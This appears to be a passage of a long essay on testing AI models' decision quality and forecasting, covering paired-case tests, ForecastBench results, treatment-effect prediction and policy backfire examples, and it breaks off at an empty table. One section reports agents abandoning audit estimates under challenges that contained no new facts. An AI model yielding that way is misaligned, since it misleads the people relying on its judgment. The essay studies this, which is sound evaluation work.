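The third experiment also measured confidence and accuracy. Without AI, people got 28% right and their average confidence was about 30. With AI, they got 10% right and their confidence was about 76. The researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took 10 cents for each wrong one, so an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. With these payoffs, accuracy with AI rose to 17%, perhaps because people asked for advice less often, but they still declined only 2% of the questions. In the fourth experiment, the researchers reminded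 people of the stakes before every question, and people with AI declined 8%, compared with 41% for people without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the results were much the same.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong, so these experiments don't measure how much AI advice harms people in general. (Stronger models often got most of the questions right.) The experiments do show that readers can become much more confident while doing worse. A survey that asks users whether an answer made them feel sure therefore measures the quality of the output rather than the quality of the decision. A test of decisions should also let the model itself decline, and give it credit when declining is the best choice.

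### Preferred options and feasible ones

Asking people which option they prefer has a similar weakness. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 moral dilemmas that originally had two. One was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone whose interests the original options left out.

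For 164 of the dilemmas, both people and models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5) wrote the added alternatives. Evaluators generally preferred the models' alternatives to the human ones, and the models' also did better on detailed structural and ethical criteria. But structural quality traded off against practical feasibility, and the most preferred alternatives were not the most feasible. Each alternative was only about 25 words long, and at that length a proposal for an independent review, for example, can sound wise without any mention of who would carry it out or how long it would take.

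A model used as a judge may favor the way models write. In a separate part of the study, 15 models and a group of people chose among all four options. The models picked one of the additions 41% of the time when a person had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. The rates for people were 60% and 62%. The two sets used different dilemmas, which could explain some of the gap. But people saw the same two sets and their choices barely changed, so the dilemmas are unlikely to explain all of it.

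### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone knows the result. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes close to measuring output quality and decision quality side by side. Models wrote research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and in a blind comparison, experts judged them against 2026 papers from the same fields. The AI proposals trailed the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success.

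Recognizing a good proposal is a separate skill from writing one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests recognition with AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Models had to say which proposal that researcher preferred.

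Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing. The others included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents.

The models' explanations suggest that they often focused on how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to, and this seems to explain some of their errors. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

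The 77% figure needs some care because the benchmark keeps the cases on which experts are unusually sure. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten points either way. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. That is a fair objection to treating the labels as the truth, although the models still did worse than people working under the same limits.

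*rTaste* (2026) reports a related result for agents that choose among their own ideas. The agents proposed five first experiments that needed few resources, then judged them. The paper found no evidence that judging them led to a better experiment than the one the agent had written down first.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one number

A test doesn't need expert opinion if the facts of the case settle the answer. In the supplier example, A is better when a failed delivery costs less than 375,000, and B is better when it costs more. A tester can write two versions of the case that differ only in the cost of a failure, 300,000 in the first and 400,000 in the second, and give the model each version in a fresh conversation. The tester counts the pair as correct only if the model picks A in the first and B in the second.

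| How the model answers | Cases correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always says B | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the figure correctly in half the pairs, otherwise says B | 75% | 50% |
| Gets each case right 75% of the time, independently | 75% | 56% |
| Always uses the figure correctly | 100% | 100% |

A model that always recommends B might write an excellent page on the value of reliable suppliers each time. Half of its recommendations would be right, and a reader who saw only those would have no reason to suspect a problem. Its pair score would be zero because its recommendation never changes with the cost of a failure.

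In general, let $c$ be the share of cases correct, $x$ the share of pairs with both cases correct, and $y$ the share with exactly one correct. Then $c = x + y/2$, and since $x + y$ cannot exceed 1,

$$2c - 1 \le x \le c.$$

A model that gets 75% of cases right could get both cases right in anywhere from 50% to 75% of pairs, and reporting only the share of correct cases hides that difference.

A model could still pass this pair with a shortcut, such as recommending the reliable supplier whenever a loss looks large. To catch this, the tester can also raise B's extra charge from 30,000 to 60,000, which raises the threshold to 750,000. A is then the better choice even when a failure costs 400,000, but a model that reacts only to the size of the loss will still recommend B.

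The prompt also has to specify that the company wants the lowest expected cost. Otherwise, a model that recommends B at 300,000 may be allowing for a small company that cannot risk a large loss. Because the prompt supplies every figure, the pair test cannot show whether the model would ask for the cost of a failure if the user left it out.

### Changes that should make no difference

The opposite test is to change something irrelevant to the choice, such as the suppliers' order or names, and check that the recommendation stays the same. Models often fail this test. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two research proposals, models changed the probability they gave to each by up to 25 percentage points.

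Pressure from other people is a less clear-cut case. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents made audit estimates and then received a message challenging them. Google's Gemma 4 31B changed its estimate 97% of the time, Claude Haiku 5.5 72%, and Claude Opus 5.5 11%, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In their explanations, the agents that gave way treated the challenger's standing as a reason to recalculate. Checking one's work after a challenge is sensible, but if the challenge contains no new facts, recalculating should normally give the same number.

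A tester has to be sure that the change is irrelevant. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested models that judge other systems' work and can inspect the evidence. A false claim about the result of an earlier check could change their verdicts. But measures that stopped models from responding to such claims could also remove helpful corrections, because an earlier check is sometimes right. So the tester needs to include both true and false claims and see whether the model can tell them apart.

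Consistency is also easy to achieve without any judgment. The model that always says B will pass every test of this kind.

### Dominated options

Most disputes about a tradeoff are about how much weight each factor deserves. A tester can avoid them by adding a dominated option, one that is no better than another option in any respect and worse in at least one. Suppose supplier C has the same 2% chance of failure as B but charges 40,000 extra, while B charges 30,000 extra. Choosing C is wrong however much the manufacturer values reliability, so the tester can mark the answer without knowing how much that is.

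The tester can also compare the model's choices with and without C on the list. C gives no new information about A or B, so adding it shouldn't change the model's recommendation from A to B. Marketing researchers have found that shoppers often shift toward an option when a clearly worse version of it appears beside it.

Avoiding dominated options is a low bar, though, because a model can reject C every time and still choose between A and B at random. The test also works only if the description is complete. If the manufacturer is in a hurry and only C can deliver next week, C isn't dominated.

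### Comparison with a computed best choice

Many decisions have far more options than two or three. In *CONDESION-BENCH*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) set models 251 investment problems. In each, a model receives news and price histories for 15 large American companies and decides how many shares of each to buy at the start of a trading day, aiming for the highest profit by the close. It also has to satisfy three conditions, such as avoiding healthcare stocks or keeping within a budget. A program uses the day's actual closing prices to find the best and worst permitted purchases, $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$. The model's choice $a$ then gets the score

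$$NU(a) = \frac{U(a) - U(a_{\min})}{U(a_{\max}) - U(a_{\min})},$$

where $U$ is the profit. If the worst permitted purchase loses 200 dollars, the best gains 300 and the model gains 50, the score is 250 divided by 500, or 0.5.

Hwang and colleagues also counted how often a purchase satisfied the conditions. GPT-4.1 met 80% of the individual conditions but satisfied all three in only 51% of the problems. That is about the rate we would expect if its mistakes were independent, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. GPT-5, which has a reasoning mode, satisfied all three in 89% of the problems. But even models that satisfied the conditions struggled to find profitable purchases.

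The budget check is more trustworthy than the profit score because it depends only on information that the model had. The profit score measures outcomes, which depend on closing prices that nobody could have known in the morning, so a careful purchase can score lower than a reckless but lucky one. Averaging over 251 problems removes some of the luck. But even an ideal investor would score well below 1, and it is hard to say how bad a model's score is without knowing how far below.

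Computing the best choice from what the model knew avoids this. The score is then the expected loss from choosing $a$ instead of the best option,

$$R(a) = \max_{b} EV(b) - EV(a).$$

In the supplier example, this distinguishes the mistake that wasted 2,000 from the one that wasted 130,000. Simply counting right and wrong answers would weight them equally. For a series of actions, the equivalent standard is a reference policy, which is a computed rule for choosing actions.

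To compute the best choice, the tester must fix the options, probabilities and values beforehand. A model could therefore score perfectly and still be poor at thinking of options, such as giving B a small standing order, or at estimating how likely A is to fail.

### Simple rules as a baseline

A model's score means more if the tester knows how a very simple method scores on the same cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that crude formulas often predict better than experts. The simplest such formula is the weighted sum from the modern version of Franklin's method, with all the weights equal.

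In one of Dawes's examples, a graduate admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated only 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave the same students. An equally weighted sum of a few facts from the applications correlated 0.48. Dawes argued that people are good at picking out which facts matter and in which direction, but much worse at combining them. The same could be true of language models. If a model reads a set of applications and predicts later ratings no better than the equally weighted sum, its careful discussion of each applicant has not improved the choice.

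The supplier example shows where this baseline is too weak to be useful. A is better on price and B is better on reliability. Scored from 0 to 1 on each, both total 1, so the rule can't choose between them. The cost of a failure isn't an attribute of either supplier, so changing it from 300,000 to 400,000 doesn't break the tie. If the rule settles ties in favor of B, it gets half the cases right and none of the pairs, the same as a model that always picks B. A tester could include each supplier's expected loss as an attribute, but calculating that is the difficult part of the task. Beating a linear rule is therefore more impressive on admissions than on cases where probabilities and costs multiply.

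### Answers the model already knows

Any of these tests can be invalid if the model's training data included the answers. The investment problems cover October 2024 to September 2025, and Hwang and colleagues restricted their main comparison to models whose training data ended before that period. The training data for a model trained in 2026 may include how those stocks performed, so testing it would require newer problems.

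Tests that use experts' verdicts have the same difficulty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. ICLR posts its reviews online, so a model's training data may include them, and a model's high score could come partly from memory.

Cases with computed answers are easier to protect from memorization, because a program can draw new prices, failure rates and losses for each pair of supplier cases, work out the threshold and change the names. If a model does well on a published set but much worse on new cases, memorization probably explains part of its score on the published set.

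Even with new numbers, a short case with two suppliers, two percentages and a loss looks like an exercise, and a model that has seen many such exercises may calculate because it recognizes the format. The tester can put the same figures into an ordinary message, such as a long complaint from a purchasing manager about B's prices, and check whether the recommendation still changes at 375,000.

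## How well models predict the direct effects of an action

In the supplier test, the tester provides every probability. In practice, somebody has to estimate them, and what they need to estimate depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to pay for a standby supplier needs to know what the standby would change, whereas someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

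The two kinds of estimate can lead to opposite conclusions, as with the firms that paid for a standby because their trade was risky. Suppose 200 firms have the following records, and firms in the same trade are otherwise alike.

| Trade | Failed deliveries, firms with a standby | Failed deliveries, firms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Safe | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
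| Both | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

A forecaster who knows only that a firm has a standby should put its chance of a failed delivery at 17%, which is higher than the 14% for a firm without one. Both forecasts are accurate. But a standby lowers the risk by ten points in risky trades and by five in safe ones, or 7.5 points on average. That average is the effect of having a standby,

$$\tau = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)],$$

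where $Y(1)$ is the result for a firm if it has a standby and $Y(0)$ is the result for the same firm if it doesn't. Nobody ever observes both for one firm, so researchers who want to measure an effect prefer to assign the action at random and compare the groups.

### Brier scores and calibration

The usual measure of a set of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

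$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Suppose one of ten contracts ends in a failed delivery.

| Stated chance of failure | Brier score | Calibration error |
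|---|---|---|
| 50% for every contract | 0.25 | 40 points |
| 30% for every contract | 0.13 | 20 points |
| 10% for every contract | 0.09 | 0 |
| 50% for two contracts, one of which fails, and 0% for the rest | 0.05 | 0 |

The last two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but only the last one could tell the manufacturer which contracts need a backup. (A real test needs far more than ten contracts.)

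A model's average score can also hide large differences between subjects. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models from 2025 150 yes-or-no questions, 25 on each of six subjects, without web access. All four got at least 84% right on geopolitics, but only 40% to 56% on finance. Adding ten news snippets per question raised every model's accuracy on finance but lowered three models' accuracy on entertainment. One model correctly predicted that applications to MATS, which it took to be an academic program, would open in March. After reading the news, it decided that MATS was the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer. Some of the study's Brier scores look unreliable. For example, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but has a Brier score of 0.40, and the highest possible score at that accuracy is 0.34 if each answer agrees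 with its stated probability.

### Whether models forecast events as well as the best people

The main comparison between models and expert forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from public databases, such as whether a stock price will be higher on a given date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The models are compared with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and describes the remaining gap as modest.

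By July 2026, AI systems had likely caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute could not rule out that the top systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate (p = 0.41 for Cassi, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from Google DeepMind and xAI). Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, which is why the institute wrote "likely".

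The first objection came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little chance to update. They normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. The newer models also answered entirely different questions, as the institute confirms in a quote in Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was.

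A second objection is that forecasters see the market's price when they answer a market question. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it may have done little more than repeat them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what score a forecaster would get by copying. For market questions, the institute takes a forecaster's Brier score, subtracts the market's own Brier score on the same questions, and adds a constant $C$, the market's average over all questions. It then converts the result $B$ to an index, $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, on which 50 is the score for always saying 50%. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003. With $C = 0.0769$, that gives

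$$100\left(1 - \sqrt{0.0830 - 0.1003 + 0.0769}\right) \approx 75.6.$$

Submitting the price shown in the prompt would have earned 70.9, and Cassi's system earned 76.6.

Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close. The comparison is slightly harsh on the forecasters, because it uses the market's price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the older price.

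A market price is a demanding standard, and a forecaster that matched it independently would be very useful. But the score alone doesn't show whether a forecaster reached the price independently or copied it, and copying is impossible for questions that have no market, such as whether one manufacturer's supplier will deliver. When the institute ran its own simpler models, their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and 51.5 is barely better than always answering 50%. Those models had no search tools, so the result probably understates what a system like Cassi's could do without a price.

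The institute had already acknowledged most of this. In its July post, it warned that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It had reported earlier that access to the market price helps. When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute explained that competing systems have tools, so the market's price on the due date is a fair reference for them. It also announced a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, but no results from that round seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects that if the new round is run like the last one, its comparison will also become less reliable over time.

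The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions during the same period. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, and Metaculus had picked the bots by their results on other questions. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of −20 means the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The bot team averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer contest. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals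 individually beat every bot in the summer.

Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, as Hatch objects, but they are skilled people who answered the same questions at the same time as the AI systems. Together with ForecastBench, the contests are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast ordinary public events about as well as very good human forecasters. These systems usually combine several models with searches and many repeated forecasts, so someone who types a question into a chatbot may get a worse forecast.

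### From events to actions

Forecasting tournaments mostly test predictions of what will happen, and skill at that may not carry over to predicting the effects of a choice. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI systems conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the best superforecasters were still ahead, but had no current measurement.

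Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead someone making a decision. For example, a bad economy may cause the Democrats to win and then continue after the election, so their victory would predict a bad economy without causing one. Comparing firms within one trade solved the same problem in the example of firms with standby suppliers. Alexander reports that a forecaster could similarly make conditional forecasts for many combinations of background facts and vary only the election result. Asking people for a thousand such forecasts would be absurd, but a model can produce them easily. At least one company does something like this, though no study has shown how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out a background fact that matters.

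It is hard to study how well models predict an action's effects because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, for example if an election had gone the other way. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on from there many times.

Predicting an effect also requires consistent estimates, because an effect is the difference between two of them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how inconsistent models' probabilities are by calculating how much a bettor could be certain to win from them. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that a stock will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, a bettor can sell it a bet on each outcome for $1.10 in total. Each bet pays $1 if it wins, and exactly one will win, so the bettor keeps 10 cents. Andrews and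 Sarkar found substantial inconsistency in forecasts about stock returns, and irrelevant details could make it ten times worse. An inconsistency of a few percentage points hardly matters in a forecast of 60%, but it could hide a standby supplier's five-point effect. This kind of test doesn't need recorded outcomes, so it could cover options that someone turned down, although probabilities can be consistent and still all be wrong.

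### Predicting the results of economics experiments

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on effects. It used experiments whose results the models could not have read. Economists often pre-register studies, publishing what they will do and measure before they have the results. Vivalt found 39 suitable papers whose results first became public in 2026. Claude Opus 5 turned each paper's pre-registered plan into questions with numerical answers, and GPT-6 Astra checked the questions, both without seeing the finished papers. For example, one question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing offers would change a shop visitor's chance of buying something.

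Most of the 14,103 questions had no clear counterpart in the finished papers. After matching and quality checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. Six models then made forecasts using only the plans, without web access. Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after that model's knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May.

Vivalt converted every effect into standard deviations, which measure how much an outcome normally varies, so that effects on purchases and test scores could be compared. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, one standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At a 10% failure rate, that is 30 percentage points, so the median error is about 1.6 points. An error of about that size was enough to reverse the choice between suppliers, though at a small expected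 cost.

A median error of 0.053 sounds impressive, but it means little until we know how large the effects were. Suppose that nine programs each have an effect of 0.05 and a tenth has an effect of 0.60. Someone who knows nothing and predicts zero every time has a median error of just 0.05. That person's mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.60^2}{10} \approx 0.038,$$

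almost all of it from the one program that worked well. Most interventions in economics have small effects, so small errors are easy to get. The informative comparison is between a model and simple rules on the same questions. The table uses the papers released since May and averages within each paper first, so that every paper counts equally.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling noise |
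|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero and 39% lower than the error from using the other papers' mean. An experiment measures an effect with some chance error, so even someone who knew the true effect would miss the published number. The last column covers only the 538 questions for which Vivalt could estimate this sampling noise. With the noise removed, Astra's error was 62% lower than the error from predicting zero.

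Vivalt checked whether the models had already seen the results by searching for earlier disclosures and asking the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for these papers. The models still beat the mean of the other papers after Vivalt removed the papers they had forecast best. Opus 4.6's training data ended in August 2025, many months before any of these results came out, yet the table shows that it did almost as well as Astra.

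Vivalt also asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles of each forecast, a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time for five of the models and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. A model's range also tended to be wider when its errors were larger, which would not happen if it had reached 80% by giving the same wide range for every forecast. A city might have two job-training programs with the same predicted effect of 0.05, but with a range of 0 to 0.10 for the first and −0.30 to 0.40 for the second. The best estimates alone would not show that the second program needs a trial before the city commits to it.

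These results are encouraging for decisions that resemble the experiments, but a model usually gets much less information. A pre-registration describes the action, the people and the outcome in detail, and often gives the size of effect the researchers hope to detect. Studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. Economists also rarely test programs they expect to fail, and few of the reported effects were harmful, so the study provides little evidence on how well models predict the effects of policies that backfire. Vivalt did not compare the models with human experts on these questions.

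### Simulating people instead of asking for the effect

Another way to predict an effect is to have the model simulate people's responses. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks how that person would respond with and without an intervention, repeats this for thousands of people, and subtracts the average response without the intervention from the average with it. Early results were promising. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, predicting them at least as well as human forecasters did.

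A new intervention has no measured effects to compare predictions with, so researchers often check whether the simulated answers look like real people's answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that this check can mislead. The study simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. The participants had reported their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and had been given a chance to take a pro-environmental action. Three small, older models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as those of simple regressions fitted to human data (23 to 24 points). But the models' estimates of the average effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates.

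If the simulated averages are wrong by $e_1$ with the intervention and by $e_0$ without it, the error in the predicted effect is $e_1 - e_0$. Suppose that real support for a policy is 60 without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 70 and 72 is wrong by ten points both times but gets the effect exactly right. A simulation that gives 60 and 57 is much closer to the real averages, but it wrongly predicts that the message reduces support.

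Li and Ji also tried choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers. That prompt, which showed the model examples of similar people's answers, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error in estimating the effect on action rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt that had the model reason from people's values to their beliefs and then to their behavior made the estimates more accurate in eight of the nine, but a researcher checking only for realism could easily have rejected it.

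Actions were harder to simulate than opinions. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking the action. In GPT-4o-mini's basic simulation the correlation was 0.39, which overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The researchers also rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite. The simulated effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the effects on action showed no consistent pattern.

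Asking for the effect directly avoids the subtraction. The model can start from what similar programs have achieved, which is usually little, and adjust for the details of the plan. A simulated person has no such reference point, and a message written to persuade may easily persuade a character whose answers the model is making up. This could explain why Vivalt's results are so much better than Li and Ji's, but Vivalt also used far stronger models, which could explain the difference too. Nobody has run both methods with the same models on the same experiments to settle the question.

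### Predicting the results of changes to AI training

AI research is a convenient field for testing predictions because its experiments quickly produce many numerical results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 records of changes to how AI systems are trained or run. Each record describes a starting setup, a change to it, and how much performance rose or fell. Claude Opus 5 had to predict the results of changes it hadn't seen. The paper scored these predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the changes in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one.

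The model averaged 0.51 across five setups when it worked only from a description of the setup, and 0.77 when it had records of other changes to the same setup. In a separate group of five, records from different setups raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73. When the model had to pick three of 16 changes to try, having records from the same setup reduced the improvement it lost by missing the best change by 58%.

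Adding records improved predictions much more than having the model deliberate longer. On one setup, increasing the reasoning effort from low to maximum raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89. Across 13 models, the weakest model with records predicted better than the strongest without them.

Prior knowledge still helped when the records were misleading. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a neural network during training. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a method that copied the nearest past cases predicted an improvement of 0.018. But this setup already used Muon. Without seeing any records, Opus 5 predicted that the change would make the result worse by 0.035, and it actually made it worse by 0.036.

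These results are much better than those on the safety research proposals in *TASTE*, where most models performed near chance. One likely reason is that the changes here were specific and had measured results, whereas *TASTE* used experts' opinions of whole proposals. The networks in the pretraining experiments were also tiny by current standards, and the effects of the same changes may be harder to predict at full scale.

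A manufacturer could likewise give a model its records of past suppliers and contracts. In Wang and colleagues' records, however, each change started from a fixed setup, so the difference in performance was the effect of the change. The manufacturer's records could mislead in the same way as those of the 200 firms, and would be more useful if they also gave the reason for each choice.

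## How well models foresee second-order effects

In the records of the 200 firms, a standby supplier lowered the risk of a failed delivery by 7.5 percentage points on average. The benefit might shrink if every firm hired one, because in a shortage they could all call the same few suppliers. A forecaster who relied on past contracts could easily miss this if few firms had standbys when those contracts were made.

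People often adapt to a change in ways that weaken or reverse its intended effect. Effects can also feed back on their causes. For example, a rumor of a shortage can lead firms to stockpile, which makes the shortage real and leads to more stockpiling. Other effects are delayed. A factory that skips maintenance saves money this year, but its machines may not break down until long after managers have reported the saving as a success.

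### How errors grow along a chain

Foreseeing such effects usually means getting several links right in a row. Let $p_i$ be the probability of predicting link $i$ correctly, given that the predictions for the earlier links were correct. The probability of getting all $n$ links right is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

A forecaster who is right 90% of the time at each step of a four-step chain will make at least one mistake in about a third of such chains, because the chance of getting all four steps right is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

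This calculation can be too pessimistic if the 90% comes from testing each link on its own. Someone who understands a market well enough to get the first link right is probably better than average at the second. In the extreme case, the same 10% of chains go wrong at every link and the other 90% are right throughout. Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the task at each link is only to predict whether one thing raises or lowers the next, and errors are independent, the final direction will be right about 70% of the time.

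Errors of size can grow too. Overestimating each of four links by 20% more than doubles the predicted effect, because $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$.

### A fine that led to more lateness

A famous example of a policy that backfired is a fine for late pickups at daycare. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private centers in Haifa, Israel, that closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children, but the contract didn't mention any penalty. After counting late pickups for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers, charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They removed it twelve weeks later.

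| Late pickups per center per week | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation can be broken into steps:

1. The direct effect of the fine is that each late pickup costs 10 shekels more. If nothing else changed, fewer parents would come late.
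2. But parents had not known what would happen if they came late too often. A small fine suggests to them that nothing worse will happen.
3. Parents try coming late more often, and the center does nothing except charge the fine. Lateness therefore climbs for a few weeks before it settles.
4. Removing the fine doesn't bring back the parents' earlier worry, so lateness stays high.

Suppose that, before the fine, a parent believes each late pickup carries a 2% chance of losing the daycare place, and that finding another would cost 1,500 shekels. The expected cost of being late is 30 shekels. If the 10-shekel fine convinces the parent that the center will never impose a harsher penalty, the expected cost falls to 10 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents came to see the extra time as a service they were buying, and so felt less obliged to be punctual.

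They did not claim that fines always work this way, and elsewhere a fine had the opposite effect. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents in 2013, and late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and explained the burden on staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Other things may have changed between the two years, but these differences fit the explanation from Haifa. Parents in Asnières still had something worse than the fine to fear.

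In *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2019), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in online surveys, and respondents expected to be less late when there was a fine. People may not foresee their own reactions well, so this is weaker evidence than the counts from real centers. Still, a model that had learned "daycare fines increase lateness" as a general rule would have given Asnières bad advice.

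### Forty policies with known results

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) covered 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured, including the Haifa fine. The study sorted them into obvious, ambiguous and counter-intuitive cases. Each of four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials in total.

Overall accuracy was 79.6%, but that figure includes 14 yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was always "no". On the other 26, where a model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, accuracy was 69.3%. It was only 39% on the daycare case.

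On these 26 questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning rather than just asking the question raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious cases and 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. Yanjie He concludes that models contain the relevant facts but cannot fully override their first intuition, and calls this a fundamental limitation of current models.

The results give this reading some support. Scores on both the obvious and the counter-intuitive cases started at around 70%. With step-by-step reasoning, scores reached 83.8% on the counter-intuitive cases, while the reported averages imply at least 96% on the obvious ones. But across all five prompts, the two groups were almost equally hard, at 69% and 68.2%, and scores varied far more between models than between the groups.

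| Model | All 26 direction questions | The 8 counter-intuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
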